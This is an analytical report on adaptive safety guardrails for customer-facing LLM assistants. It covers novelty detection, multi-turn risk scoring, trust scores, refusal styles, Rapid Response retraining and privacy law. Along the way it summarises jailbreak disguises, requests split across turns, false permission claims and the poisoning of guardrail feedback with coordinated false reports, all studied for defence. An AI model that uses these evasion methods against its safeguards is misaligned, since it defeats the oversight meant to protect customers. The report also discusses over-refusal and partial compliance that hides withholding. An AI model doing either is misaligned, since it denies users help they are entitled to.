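Nearest-neighbour scoring suits training data that cover many separate subjects. If half the examples concern tolls and half concern medicine, a message on a third subject could lie between the two groups, close to their average but far from every example. A score based on distance from the average might miss it, but its nearest-neighbour score would be high.

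SESG keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data. By design, about 1% of familiar traffic would exceed this threshold, so a service with 10,000 familiar messages a day would produce about 100 false alarms. To spare the security team from reviewing them all, SESG groups similar conversations and sends the team only groups of at least 30. The team decides whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. After each round of retraining, SESG recalculates the threshold with the new examples included, so a threat it has learned no longer counts as new.

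The minimum of 30 messages reduces false alarms, but it delays the response to rare threats and means that a single attack would never reach the team. If a new fraud appeared twice a day and half of those messages scored above the threshold, the group would take a month to reach the team.

The score's usefulness is largely unproven, because Ming and colleagues don't report a separate test of it or how many of their 15 threats it found. They acknowledge that they learn about new kinds of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling help getting through.

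Results from Ganguly and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They measured how far harmful requests lay from a collection of safe text, using plain versions of both distances. The table shows how often a harmful text looked more unusual than a safe one, with 50% equal to chance:

| Kind of test set | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests, six sets | 22% to 54% | 22% to 67% |
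| Toxic language, five sets | – | 77% to 84% |

On most sets of harmful requests, the scores were below 50%, so the harmful texts looked more ordinary than the safe ones. Toxic language is easier to detect because its vocabulary is distinctive. The comparison with SESG is loose because SESG measures distance from both harmful and safe training examples and doesn't need to flag harms that the guardrail already covers. AdaptiveGuard probably did much better with the Mahalanobis distance because it used features trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

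Ganguly and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, T3, which learns only from safe text. It describes each message by four measures of its neighbourhood in three embedding models, and flags messages whose measures are unusual. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of harmful texts, one version wrongly flagged 2% of safe texts in a test on offensive language. In tests on three sets of harmful requests, the rates were 17%, 45% and 59%.

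T3's best results may partly reflect differences between datasets. It separated violations of workplace policy from safe text almost perfectly, but the safe text came from general collections. Without harmless workplace questions in the test, we can't tell whether T3 detected the violations or just the subject. T3 also compares each message with others in the same test batch. Removing the two measures that make this comparison raised the false positive rate from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. The comparison might help less with batches of live messages, in which attacks are rare.

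The closest thing to a test on unusual harmless messages used safe prompts that chatbots often refuse by mistake. T3 flagged 22% to 25% of them while catching 95% of the harmful prompts. But T3 had been trained on 3,500 safe prompts from the same collection, so the test prompts resembled its training data.

### New harms in ordinary language

Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on the six threats that SESG had learned. The table gives each system's final F1:

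| Threat | What was new | AdaptiveGuard's novelty check | AdaptiveGuard | SESG |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Role-play disguise | Form | Fired | 94.49% | 97.87% |
| Classical Chinese disguise | Form | Fired | 93.59% | 96.24% |
| Mathematical disguise | Form | Fired | 92.52% | 97.00% |
| Help with gambling | Content | Fired | 86.35% | 98.20% |
| Dangerous safety advice | Content | Did not fire | 70.05% | 99.22% |
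| False claims about territory | Content | Did not fire | 18.80% | 99.12% |

AdaptiveGuard did well on the three disguises. On a separate set of published role-play attacks, it scored slightly higher than SESG, 98.85% against 97.08%. Its novelty check did not fire on two of the threats, so it received no updates for them and was scored without having trained on them.

The test for dangerous advice had 128 harmful messages and only 56 harmless ones, so a guardrail that flagged every message would have had an F1 score of 82%, higher than the 70.05% this guardrail scored.

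Ming and colleagues explain that neither kind of message looks anomalous. One example asks about the chilli paste in a city's hot pot and assumes a false claim about which country the city belongs to. Another advises switching on an extractor fan during a gas leak. The sentences are short, grammatical and about everyday subjects. They are harmful because they are false, which a measure of distance cannot detect.

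AdaptiveGuard's distance measure may make this worse. It uses features from a model trained to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, and such a model tends to keep only the information that helped with that task. If no training example depended on the difference between turning on a fan and opening a window, both pieces of advice could end up close to the average safe prompt.

The novelty check did flag gambling, which was also a new harm described in plain words, so ordinary language can't be the whole explanation. Gambling has its own vocabulary of stakes and odds, which may have been rare in the training data, while advice about gas leaks shares most of its words with harmless household questions. A new harm thus seems easier to notice when its subject is also new.

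The comparison is limited because SESG's developers ran it and because Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard for jailbreaks, not false claims. On the four threats where AdaptiveGuard's novelty check fired, it marked only 20% to 60% of the examples as unusual. SESG's developers still let AdaptiveGuard train on all of them, so its scores on those threats could be higher than it would have achieved on its own.

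More importantly, people had confirmed all six threats before SESG trained on them, whereas AdaptiveGuard had to detect them itself, so the experiment did not compare two ways of noticing a threat. SESG's high scores show that retraining works once a person has described the threat, but not that its nearest-neighbour score would have flagged the territorial claims or the dangerous advice. Ming and colleagues argue that new kinds of harm lie far from the training data in meaning, even when their form is ordinary. This is plausible for gambling, but if the training data include harmless advice about gas leaks, dangerous advice about them would have close neighbours and a low score.

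Ganguly and colleagues found the same difficulty in an extreme case. They used pairs of chatbot answers and treated the one people preferred as safe. The two answers often differed by only a few words, and the "safe" ones also contained a lot of profanity. No method did significantly better than chance. T3 did much better on an attack that makes harmful requests resemble students' questions, ranking them as more unusual than safe prompts 98% of the time. So a message that seems innocent to a person can still be statistically unusual, as long as the safe examples don't already contain similar text.

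### Watching what a message does

Piet and colleagues tried a different signal, which ignores how a message looks and measures its effect on a model. Their *active monitoring* works like this:

1. A moderation tool checks the model's answer. If it finds no harm, the process stops.
2. If the answer is harmful, an LLM separates the suspected disguise from the request inside it.
3. The system combines the disguise with ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model.
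4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

A disguise that works for many unrelated requests is probably a jailbreak, even if nobody has seen anything like it. The researchers tested this idea on two types of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data. Among attacks that had produced a harmful answer, active monitoring caught 51% of one type and 79% of the other, while their detector that retrains weekly on its own labels caught 10% and 14%.

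On more familiar jailbreaks, active monitoring did worse than the retrained detector. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. It also cannot start until the model has answered, and checking each suspicious message takes many model calls. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts to new attacks.

A strange but harmless message rarely triggers active monitoring, because the model's answer to it is usually harmless too. This is an advantage over novelty detection, which can't distinguish a new attack from a new topic. But the moderation tool has to detect the harm in the answer. If it fails to identify the risk that an extractor fan could ignite gas, the process stops at the first step. Active monitoring can therefore detect new kinds of messages that lead to known harms, but few new harms.

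### A test on dated traffic

The table shows what each signal is likely to detect. Only the first and last rows are based on direct tests, and neither system has been tested on all three kinds of threat in live traffic.

| Signal | New disguise for a known harm | Harm on a new subject | New harm on a familiar subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard's distance from the average | Usually | Sometimes | Probably not |
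| SESG's distance from the nearest examples | Not tested | Plausible, but not tested | Probably not |
| Active monitoring of effects | Often | Only if the moderation tool recognises the harm | Only if the moderation tool recognises the harm |

A fair test would run all three on the same stream of real messages, in the order they arrived. Piet and colleagues offer a model for this with a benchmark of about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages spread over ten months of 2023. They compare detectors at fixed false positive rates. The harmless messages come from real conversations, so their subjects change over time, as those of a company's messages would. But the benchmark covers only jailbreaks that work in a single message and for many different requests, so it can't show whether a detector would notice a new kind of harm.

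Sangfor could fill that gap with its own records by restoring the guardrail as it stood on 30 March 2026, before SESG's first update, and replaying the traffic from April to June. Each detector would have to run without any information about the 15 threats that people later confirmed. The replay should include harmless messages of unfamiliar kinds, such as questions about a newly launched product or messages in a language the service had rarely received. Reviewers would also need to label a random sample of the messages that no detector flagged, because the confirmed list leaves out any threat that everybody missed.

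For each threat, Sangfor could then compare when a detector would have flagged it with when a person reported it. It should also count how many harmless messages or clusters the security team would have had to review. A detector that finds gambling requests a week before the bank complains is worth a lot of reviewing, but it adds little if it finds them a week after the complaint.

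## Whether conversation history and user identity reveal intent

AdaptiveGuard's novelty check examines one message at a time, and Sangfor's SESG learns only from single requests and exchanges. Some researchers argue that a guardrail can't judge intent from so little text. An attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, and a question that is legitimate from one person may be dangerous from another. The guardrail would need the earlier conversation or the user's identity to detect such cases. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), an assessment of 15 models, concludes that single-prompt tests understate the risk from repeated attempts, though Cisco sells AI security products.

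Others reply that history and identity are weak signals of intent and easy to fake. Honest customers also change the subject, ask a lot of questions and mention personal details. A guardrail that flags this behaviour could penalise them, while an attacker could avoid detection by imitating a trustworthy customer.

### Adding up risk over a conversation

A framework from July 2026 scores the conversation as a whole. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, combine three signals:

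- *Semantic drift* is the distance between the user's original purpose and the current state of the conversation. An embedding model turns each into a vector, e₀ and e_t, and S₁ = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t).
- *Accumulated information*, S₂, measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, place or organisation. A restricted fact counts seven times as much as a public one. The formula also squares the share of a profile that the assistant has revealed, so the signal rises faster as the profile nears completion.
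- *Growing compliance*, S₃, is the rate at which the assistant's refusals have declined over the last few turns.

With the default weights, the fused score is

risk = 0.35 × S₁/2 + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × σ(κS₃)

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the refusal rate is steady. The constant κ controls how much a change in that rate affects the score.

A score of 0.45 triggers a warning by default. Mishra and colleagues recommend a graded response that begins by asking the user to clarify what she wants. If the risk persists, the system could require a confirmation or an extra identity check, switch to a more cautious model, and finally end the conversation and keep a record for review. They tested only the scoring, so there is no evidence yet of how honest users would react to these responses or how many attackers they would stop.

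### How well the scores work

The researchers generated 1,200 conversations from templates, each with eight user messages. Half were attacks of three types: splitting a forbidden request into parts, wearing down the assistant's refusals, and collecting facts about a person. Each type had harmless counterparts of the same length on similar subjects. The main measure was how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing would give 50%.

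The fused score reached only 60%. At a setting meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged 67% of the harmless conversations. One reason was that the harmless conversations about people concerned historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names and places than the attacks.

The fused score did worse than guessing on real harmless chats. Mishra and colleagues compared 132 of these chats with 750 human-written attacks of the same length, and the score ranked the attack higher only 8% of the time. They attribute this to semantic drift, which rises whenever a chat covers varied subjects. But in a larger version of the test, with 222 harmless chats, drift alone ranked the attack higher 62% of the time, while the fused score did so only 6% of the time. Accumulated information therefore seems a likelier cause, since ordinary chats can also mention many people and places.

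A small neural network called CRA-Net combines the same signals with a few others, such as the length of each reply, and does much better. Its most robust version scored 92% on the template conversations, and the same again after an LLM had reworded the templates. The larger test with human-written attacks gave these results:

| Detector | How often an attack scored higher than a harmless chat |
|---|---:|
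| Fused score | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, reading the whole conversation | 70% |
| CRA-Net, most robust version | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, reading the whole conversation | 99.7% |

History therefore contains useful evidence, but a general guardrail that reads the whole conversation may extract it better than three purpose-built signals. CRA-Net is much smaller, though, and gives a new score after each message. The Qwen3Guard result may also be unreliable, because the paper reports that Qwen3Guard flagged every harmless chat at the setting that caught 90% of attacks. That is impossible with such a good ranking, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

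Even a good ranking is useful only with a suitable threshold. With a threshold chosen on template conversations, a simpler version of CRA-Net caught only 21% of the human-written attacks. In another test, raising the robust version's threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced the share of 1,000 harmless chats that it flagged from 100% to zero. A company would have to set the threshold on its own traffic, and a small change in how customers write could then make that threshold unsuitable.

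CRA-Net also performs poorly on types of attack absent from its training. When trained on four types and tested on the fifth, with each type left out in turn, it averaged 65%. It scored only 26% when the type left out was requests split into parts.

### DeepContext's running memory

Instead of calculating signals that people have defined, a guardrail can learn what to remember. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, present a system of this kind from the company Highflame, published in February. It processes each message in three steps:

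1. A small language model turns the user's latest message into a vector, e_t, with more weight on the words that matter most for safety.
2. A recurrent network combines this vector with a running state, a list of 2,048 numbers that it carries over from earlier messages.
3. A classifier uses the new state and the latest message to decide whether the conversation is harmful. It receives the message separately so that it can catch a blatant attack with no history behind it.

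The network updates each number in the state, h, with the formula

h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_{t−1} + z_t × h̃_t

Here h̃_t is a proposed new value, and z_t, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves toward it. If the old value is 0.5, the proposed value is 1.0 and z_t is 0.2, the new value is 0.6. The network learns from examples when to keep old information and when to replace it. Because the state has a fixed size, a long conversation takes no more computation per message than a short one.

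Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. They compared it with nine other guardrails and models on 800 harmless conversations and 210 attacks that were each spread over several messages. The table shows five of the nine. The delays for GPT-5 nano and Azure include the time to reach a cloud service.

| Guardrail | Recall | Precision | F1 | Delay per message |
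|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 84% | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 76% | 67% | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 57% | 83% | 67% | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 81% | 65% | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 42% | 65% | 51% | 43 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% | 19% | 77 ms |

DeepContext detected attacks after an average of 4.2 turns. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. Some of these mistakes involved complicated requests to use software tools.

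More history did not help an ordinary guardrail, Llama Guard 4, which had an F1 of 51% when it read the last five turns and 42% when it read the whole conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues think that the harmless messages dilute the evidence of an attack. Studies of Qwen3Guard had conflicting results. It ranked conversations almost perfectly in the study by Mishra and colleagues, but a larger version caught only 36% of attacks in the DeepContext test. The two studies used different attacks, and a guardrail can also rank conversations well but miss attacks because its threshold is too high.

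The results don't show how much of DeepContext's lead comes from its memory. It also came first on a separate test of single prompts, which have no history to remember, with an F1 of 98% against 88% for the next best system. Its training data may therefore explain part of its lead on longer conversations. Conversation length could be another factor, since the attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations four. In one popular dataset, every gradual attack has three user messages and every other conversation has one, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect score. Mishra and colleagues used equally long conversations to avoid this problem.

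Highflame's staff ran the test on their own product, DeepContext. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, although no conversation appeared in both sets. A company considering DeepContext would need to test it on its own customers' conversations, including long, harmless ones.

### When honest customers change their minds

Those long, harmless conversations would often include changes of plan. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, created a benchmark called IntentFlux, published in September, to study how well AI agents cope with them. It represents what the user wants as a set of goals, G, which can change in three ways:

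- Add a goal: G ∪ {g}
- Delete a goal: G \ {g}
- Replace a goal: (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

The researchers took 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries, and had an LLM play a user who changes the request before asking for the result. The eight models they tested completed 58% to 64% of the tasks perfectly when the user stated the final request directly, but only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes.

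The length of the conversation accounts for little of this loss. In a comparison that also gave partial credit, the average score was 78% for a single message, 73% for a long conversation in which the goal stayed the same, and 47% for an equally long one in which the goal changed.

IntentFlux measures whether agents do what the user finally asked for, not whether guardrails raise false alarms. But its honest users behave in ways that a drift score would count as risk. Suppose a driver asks what her last trip cost, and the assistant declines to show it until she logs in. She logs in, then says she has found the price in the app and wants to update her address instead. The assistant shows her the address and the cars on her account. She asks to add her daughter as a driver, changes her mind because her daughter is getting her own tag, and finally asks about airport parking.

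She has replaced, added and deleted goals, and none of her requests is suspicious. With invented but plausible values, all three of the signals that Mishra and colleagues use would still rise:

| Part of the score | First message | Last message | Innocent explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Semantic drift, S₁/2 | 0 | 0.45 | Parking has little to do with the price of a trip |
| Accumulated information, S₂ | 0 | 0.30 | She asked to see her own details |
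| Growing compliance, σ(κS₃) | 0.50 | 0.80 | The assistant stopped refusing once she had logged in |
| Fused score | 0.10 | 0.453 | |

The final score is 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80, just above the warning level of 0.45.

A guardrail could avoid some of these alarms by measuring drift from the user's current goals instead of her original purpose. Zhang and colleagues' StateForge system keeps an up-to-date list of these goals for an agent. On conversations with a moderate number of changes, it raised the average score from 37% to 47%. Even a perfect list supplied by the researchers raised the score only to 55%, so old requests in the conversation still caused mistakes. A guardrail would also have to distinguish a new goal from a new stage of an attack, which IntentFlux doesn't test.

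### Giving some users more access

Another approach looks at the person as well as the conversation. Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, which they revised in 2025, give each user a trust score, T, that determines how much sensitive information the model may provide:

T = η × AT + (1 − η) × DT

AT is *authority-verified trust*, which comes from outside organisations that confirm facts such as the user's profession. DT is *direct interaction trust*, which comes from the user's past messages. The weight η depends on how reliable the organisation is. If the organisation is in the top rank, η is 1 and the user's behaviour has no separate weight.

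The formula for direct trust is

DT = (a + w × IC + 1) ÷ (a + n × b + 2)

where a and b are the numbers of safe and unsafe messages, with older ones counting less. IC measures how similar the latest message is to earlier ones, and w and n are weights that the operator chooses. Suppose w is 1, n is 5, IC is 0.7 and all the messages are recent. A user with eight safe messages scores 9.7/10, or 0.97. If the guardrail labels one more message unsafe, the score falls to 9.7/15, or 0.65. In one of the paper's examples, sensitive information requires a score of 0.8.

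Scoring users on past behaviour has weaknesses. An attacker can reach 0.97 by asking eight harmless questions, although the system can require a higher score from users with weaker credentials. One false alarm can drop an honest user to 0.65, and she would then have to rebuild trust. The similarity term also lowers the score of anyone who changes the subject, as the driver did.

Hu and colleagues tested the system with 520 harmful prompts, 3,000 safe ones and invented user profiles. For a highly trusted expert, it allowed 97.5% of sensitive questions within the expert's field and 0.8% of those outside it. GPT-4 allowed 27.2% and 3.1%, while the original Llama Guard allowed 96.3% and 89.9%. Credentials can thus make access much more precise. But the profiles were accurate by design, so the test didn't cover people who lie about their profession or steal an expert's account. The system rechecks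 credentials after every ten high-risk interactions, so a thief might get several answers before the next check.

The attributes that can raise or lower verified trust are also open to objection, because they include social reputation and family background as well as job title and professional achievements. A toll company would find it hard to justify giving a driver less help because of her family background.

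Later work also varies access but ties it more closely to the conversation. Albrethsen and colleagues criticise the trust system for considering only a limited window of recent messages, because an attacker can spread an attack over a longer period. They suggest, as future work, that an assistant should gradually lose access to sensitive documents as the risk in a conversation rises. Mishra and colleagues' proposal for extra identity checks is similar. *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a newsletter from Cisco's threat research group, Talos, argues that each organisation should choose its own guardrails. This would help security teams, who often have legitimate reasons to ask about attacks, but the newsletter offers it as an opinion, not a tested design.

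### Claims of permission

A system that varies access by user needs better proof of a user's permissions than a statement in the chat. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of how attackers use AI, found that a simple false claim of permission was usually enough to get a model to comply.

A company should therefore verify a user's authority outside the conversation, through a login that ignores claims typed in the chat. This is little inconvenience to honest employees, because they can sign in through the staff system.

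A user's identity doesn't reveal their intent. A driver's former partner may know her password and log in as her, and an employee using their own account may look up a neighbour's trips out of curiosity. A login establishes what an account may do, but not who is typing or why. Sending a code to the driver's phone would protect her from the former partner better than trying to infer his motives from his messages.

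A high conversation score could be one reason to ask for such a code, but a low score should never replace a required check, because an attacker can keep a conversation looking ordinary.

### How to answer when intent is uncertain

Some doubtful requests involve no account, so an identity check can't settle them, and the assistant has to choose an answer without knowing why the user is asking. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react to the possible answers. Each of their 480 participants rated eight responses from simulated chatbots. For each question, the researchers gave the participant a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. For example, the reason for requesting classic jokes might be to use them in a light-hearted book or to adapt them to offend people.

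The responses were of five kinds:

| Response | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | Declines without a reason |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason |
| Redirection | Declines and offers related information |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable details, and doesn't say that it is refusing |
| Full compliance | Answers completely |

Participants liked full compliance best, whether their assigned reason for asking was harmless or malicious, so satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. Among the other four response types, they rated partial compliance highest and direct refusal lowest. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as direct refusal did. The reason for asking had almost no effect on the ratings overall. The ratings depended most on whether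 the response matched the participant's expectations.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should concentrate on writing better refusals instead of detecting intent. This is sensible when intent is uncertain, because a general answer gives an honest user something and an attacker little. But detecting intent would still be valuable, because their results show that honest users preferred a full answer to a partial one, and a guardrail can safely give full answers only if it can distinguish these users from attackers.

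The participants were all in the United States. They were also playing a role, and someone with a real problem might be less satisfied with a vague answer. Each exchange consisted of a single question and a prepared response. In a real conversation, an attacker could ask for one general answer after another and combine them. Mishra and colleagues try to measure this kind of accumulation. The study recorded how people felt about the answers but did not test how much an attacker could learn from them.

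Partial compliance, as the study defines it, also hides that the assistant is withholding information. A customer might conclude that no better answer exists and give up. A toll assistant could be more open. If someone who isn't logged in asks which address is on an account, it could explain that account holders can see and change their address after signing in. This tells the account holder what to do next without revealing anything about her to a stranger. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this combination of a general answer and an open refusal, but explained refusals did relatively well on transparency, so customers might well accept it.

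## Who may teach the guardrail, and what it may remember

In some systems, a customer's complaint about an unhelpful answer changes the guardrail. LiSA, for example, writes rules from users' reports. AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues, updates itself on unusual prompts, so it can learn from a message even if nobody reports it. Such guardrails can correct mistakes their developers never noticed, but they also give outsiders some influence over what is blocked later.

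That influence can do harm through honest error or deliberate corruption, and in either direction:

| | Guardrail becomes too permissive | Guardrail becomes too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Customers misread the refund policy and report correct refusals as mistakes | Customers report a correct but unwelcome answer about a fine as harmful |
| Deliberate corruption | Someone sends false reports so that his own requests will get through later | Someone sends false reports so that the guardrail blocks questions about a rival |

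A system can learn the wrong behavior even from accurate reports. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers on self-updating AI agents and related systems, describes research in which experience from harmless tasks made agents more likely to act and less likely to refuse. A guardrail that learns from hundreds of justified complaints about refusals could also start refusing too little, so checking each report separately isn't enough.

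### Rapid Response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers stop looking for a guardrail that resists every jailbreak and instead respond quickly to the first few that succeed. Their method has three steps:

1. A check after the event finds a jailbreak that worked.
2. An LLM writes up to 1,000 variations that keep the style of the jailbreak but ask for other harmful things. The researchers call this *proliferation*.
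3. The guardrail learns from the variations, together with ordinary messages.

They tested five ways of using the variations on six types of attack, with Llama Guard 2 protecting three chat models. Retraining the guardrail worked best. With one example of each type, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Patterns written by an LLM cut the success rate of the same types by a factor of more than 15, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did.

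Most of the benefit came from proliferation. When the researchers retrained the guardrail on only the single observed examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar and unseen variants, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variations. Proliferation therefore gives each observed example a lot of influence, whether or not the example is genuine.

Retraining raised refusals of ordinary messages only slightly. However, the ordinary messages used for training and for measuring refusals came from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably helped. A company whose customers write differently might get more false alarms.

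The method also cannot start until some attacks have succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it best suited to threats where each failure does little harm. A toll company could accept a few embarrassing jokes during retraining, but not the disclosure of a driver's address to a violent former partner.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Anthropic now uses Rapid Response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which protect against serious misuse, and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods. The paper also shows that outsiders can poison this process, so that the updated guardrail blocks harmless messages or misses harmful ones. Peng and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers who knew about the technique might exploit it.

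### Why random errors are an easy test

LiSA kept most of its improvement when Kim and colleagues reversed a random fifth of the reports it received. This result is reassuring about careless customers, but it is little evidence of how LiSA would handle a coordinated attacker.

Suppose a rule needs five reports that agree. If each report independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that five particular reports are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But an attacker with five accounts can submit five wrong reports at any time.

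An attacker can also concentrate false reports on one subject. Suppose there are 500 honest reports spread evenly over 50 subjects. Reversing 10% of them at random leaves about one false report and nine honest ones on each subject. But if an attacker instead adds 15 false reports on one subject, they outnumber the ten honest ones there, although they make up only about 3% of the total.

The simulated errors were also mild. Every report in LiSA's experiment concerned a real mistake, and the only possible answers were "allow" and "refuse". A false report reversed the correct answer, so it could only confirm the wrong answer the guardrail had already given. A real attacker could report correct decisions as mistakes and cause errors the guardrail wasn't making before.

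A harder test would let an adversary choose the subject, wording and timing of a fixed number of reports. It would then measure errors on that subject as well as overall.

### Safeguards on updates

Companies can check an update before release, limit its effects or reverse it afterwards. Each safeguard leaves a different gap:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What can still get through | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
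| Human confirmation | Misread policies and obvious inventions | False examples that look genuine | Hours, plus any wait for a reviewer |
| Evidence threshold | Isolated errors | A shared misunderstanding, or one person with many accounts | Until enough reports arrive |
| Tests on protected data | Damage to skills that the tests cover | Damage on subjects that the tests omit | Short, unless people must label new cases |
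| Limit on each reporter | One person's repeated reports | Coordinated accounts | Little for common problems, but long for one that affects a single customer |
| Staged release | A sudden rise in false alarms | A permissive rule that an attacker saves for later | Days |
| Rollback | Further harm after discovery | Anything that nobody notices | None before release |

Human confirmation takes less time than one might expect. Ming and colleagues report that it takes about 2 hours per threat at Sangfor. It works best when the reviewer is independent of whoever proposes the change. *Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber arranges this for its customer-facing agents. A program groups past errors and drafts changes to the list of permitted requests, but it can't alter the labels, approve its own draft or change the live policy.

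Evidence thresholds can be stricter for permissive rules, whose mistakes customers rarely report, than for restrictive ones. Kim and colleagues built separate thresholds into LiSA but set both to 0.55, which requires five reports with no contradictions. By their formula, a threshold of 0.8 for "allow" rules would require 13 such reports. If reports on a subject arrive twice a week, the wait would grow from two and a half weeks to six and a half. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that separate thresholds control the balance between the two kinds of error.

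Tests are useful only if the people or programs that propose an update can't tune it to pass. Uber requires each draft to pass tests on three sets of cases that played no part in suggesting the change: clear-cut cases, attacks with difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. Lattice restores its old rules when its score falls, but it has no such separate cases.

Damage confined to one subject may barely change an overall score. If 1% of harmless messages concern motorcycles and a corrupted update blocks all of them, the overall false positive rate rises by at most one percentage point. A company should therefore set error limits for each important subject as well as for the total.

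To catch gradual losses like those that SESG's five-point limit could miss, Chen and colleagues propose keeping a fixed set of test messages and comparing each new version with the original:

BD_t = d(b(A₀), b(A_t))

BD stands for boundary drift. A₀ is the original system, and A_t is the version after t updates. For each system, b lists its decisions on the test messages, and d measures how far two lists differ. In the simplest case, d is the share of decisions that have changed, so 30 changes in 1,000 give a drift of 3%. Drift doesn't measure whether the changes are improvements, so people still have to read the 30 cases.

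Some experimental evidence supports limits on each reporter. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe a test on agents that learn reusable skills from records of past tasks. An attacker had supplied 3 of the 30 records. A check for independent sources stopped all 25 harmful skills that the system would otherwise have adopted. They caution that the test included few harmless cases and that coordinated contributors might imitate independent ones. A toll company could make such imitation harder by counting only reports from customers with a registered vehicle and a payment history.

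Uber releases new policies in stages. A new version first runs in *shadow mode*, where it classifies a sample of real messages but its decisions have no effect. It then handles a limited share of traffic before becoming fully active. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmless messages a day and sends 10% of them to the new version. If that version wrongly blocks 4% instead of 2%, the company needs eight days to collect the 800 or so messages that give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In shadow mode, the new version could classify every message and provide similar evidence in about a day, although people would have to check the cases where the two versions' decisions differ.

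Rollback is easy when each version is a separate file, as at Uber, where the old policy stays in place or is restored if a rollout goes wrong. Removing the influence of one bad report is harder. Chen and colleagues cite an attack on agents' learned skills in which 80% of successful attacks still worked after the poisoned records were gone, because the skills remained. A guardrail needs a record of which reports led to each rule, so that deleting a false report also triggers a review of the rules based on it.

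These delays conflict with the purpose of Rapid Response, since an attack can continue while the company checks its update. As a compromise, the company could release a new restriction quickly but have it expire after a day unless a person confirms it. Each false restriction an attacker triggers could then cause at most a day of wrongful refusals. Rules that loosen the guardrail should wait for human confirmation and the full set of tests.

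### Using customers' conversations

Most of these methods need stored conversations. LiSA rebuilds its rules from all the reports it has received, SESG retrains on its old examples, and a reviewer has to read a report to judge it. These records may hold card numbers, addresses and illnesses that customers disclosed by accident.

Chatbot companies already keep some conversations for years. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) found that one provider extends storage from 30 days to five years when a user agrees to training, although the user can still delete a chat earlier. Conversations that staff have reviewed can remain for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. At two or more providers, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down silently overrides the user's opt-out from training for the entire conversation. A driver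 who reports a wrongful refusal this way might also hand over the card number she typed earlier in the chat. A company could avoid this by redacting the disputed exchange and attaching only that to the report.

Australian law matters most for Transurban's local customers. *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says that a company may use personal information for the purpose it was collected for. Any other use requires consent, unless it is related to the original purpose (directly related, for sensitive information such as health details) and the customer would reasonably expect it. The OAIC adds that companies may find it hard to show that customers would reasonably expect AI-related uses, and recommends asking for consent or offering a real chance to opt out.

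A toll company could argue that customers expect it to learn from attacks on its own assistant. That seems reasonable for a jailbreak, but less so for a message about losing a job. The company also could not simply change its privacy terms and train on old chats. According to iTnews' *OAIC draws lines on data usage for generative AI training*, the regulator considers notices and changed terms unlikely to establish consent for data a company already holds.

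Attackers could also opt out, which would keep their methods out of the training data if the guardrail learned only from people who had agreed. The company might therefore need a separate, narrower legal basis for keeping messages it has confirmed as attacks.

European guidance is still developing. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) deal specifically with LLM systems, and a version of the draft lists continuous adaptation among the features that may challenge traditional safeguards. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office is preparing a code of practice on AI and is interested in how chatbots gather personal data over time, according to Brandstätter's *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* (2026).

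### What redaction loses

A company can reduce the conflict by learning from redacted logs. Uber's routine records contain each decision, the policy version and the response time, but not the text. When engineers keep text to improve the guardrail, they take only a sample, redact or trim it, restrict access and delete it after a set period.

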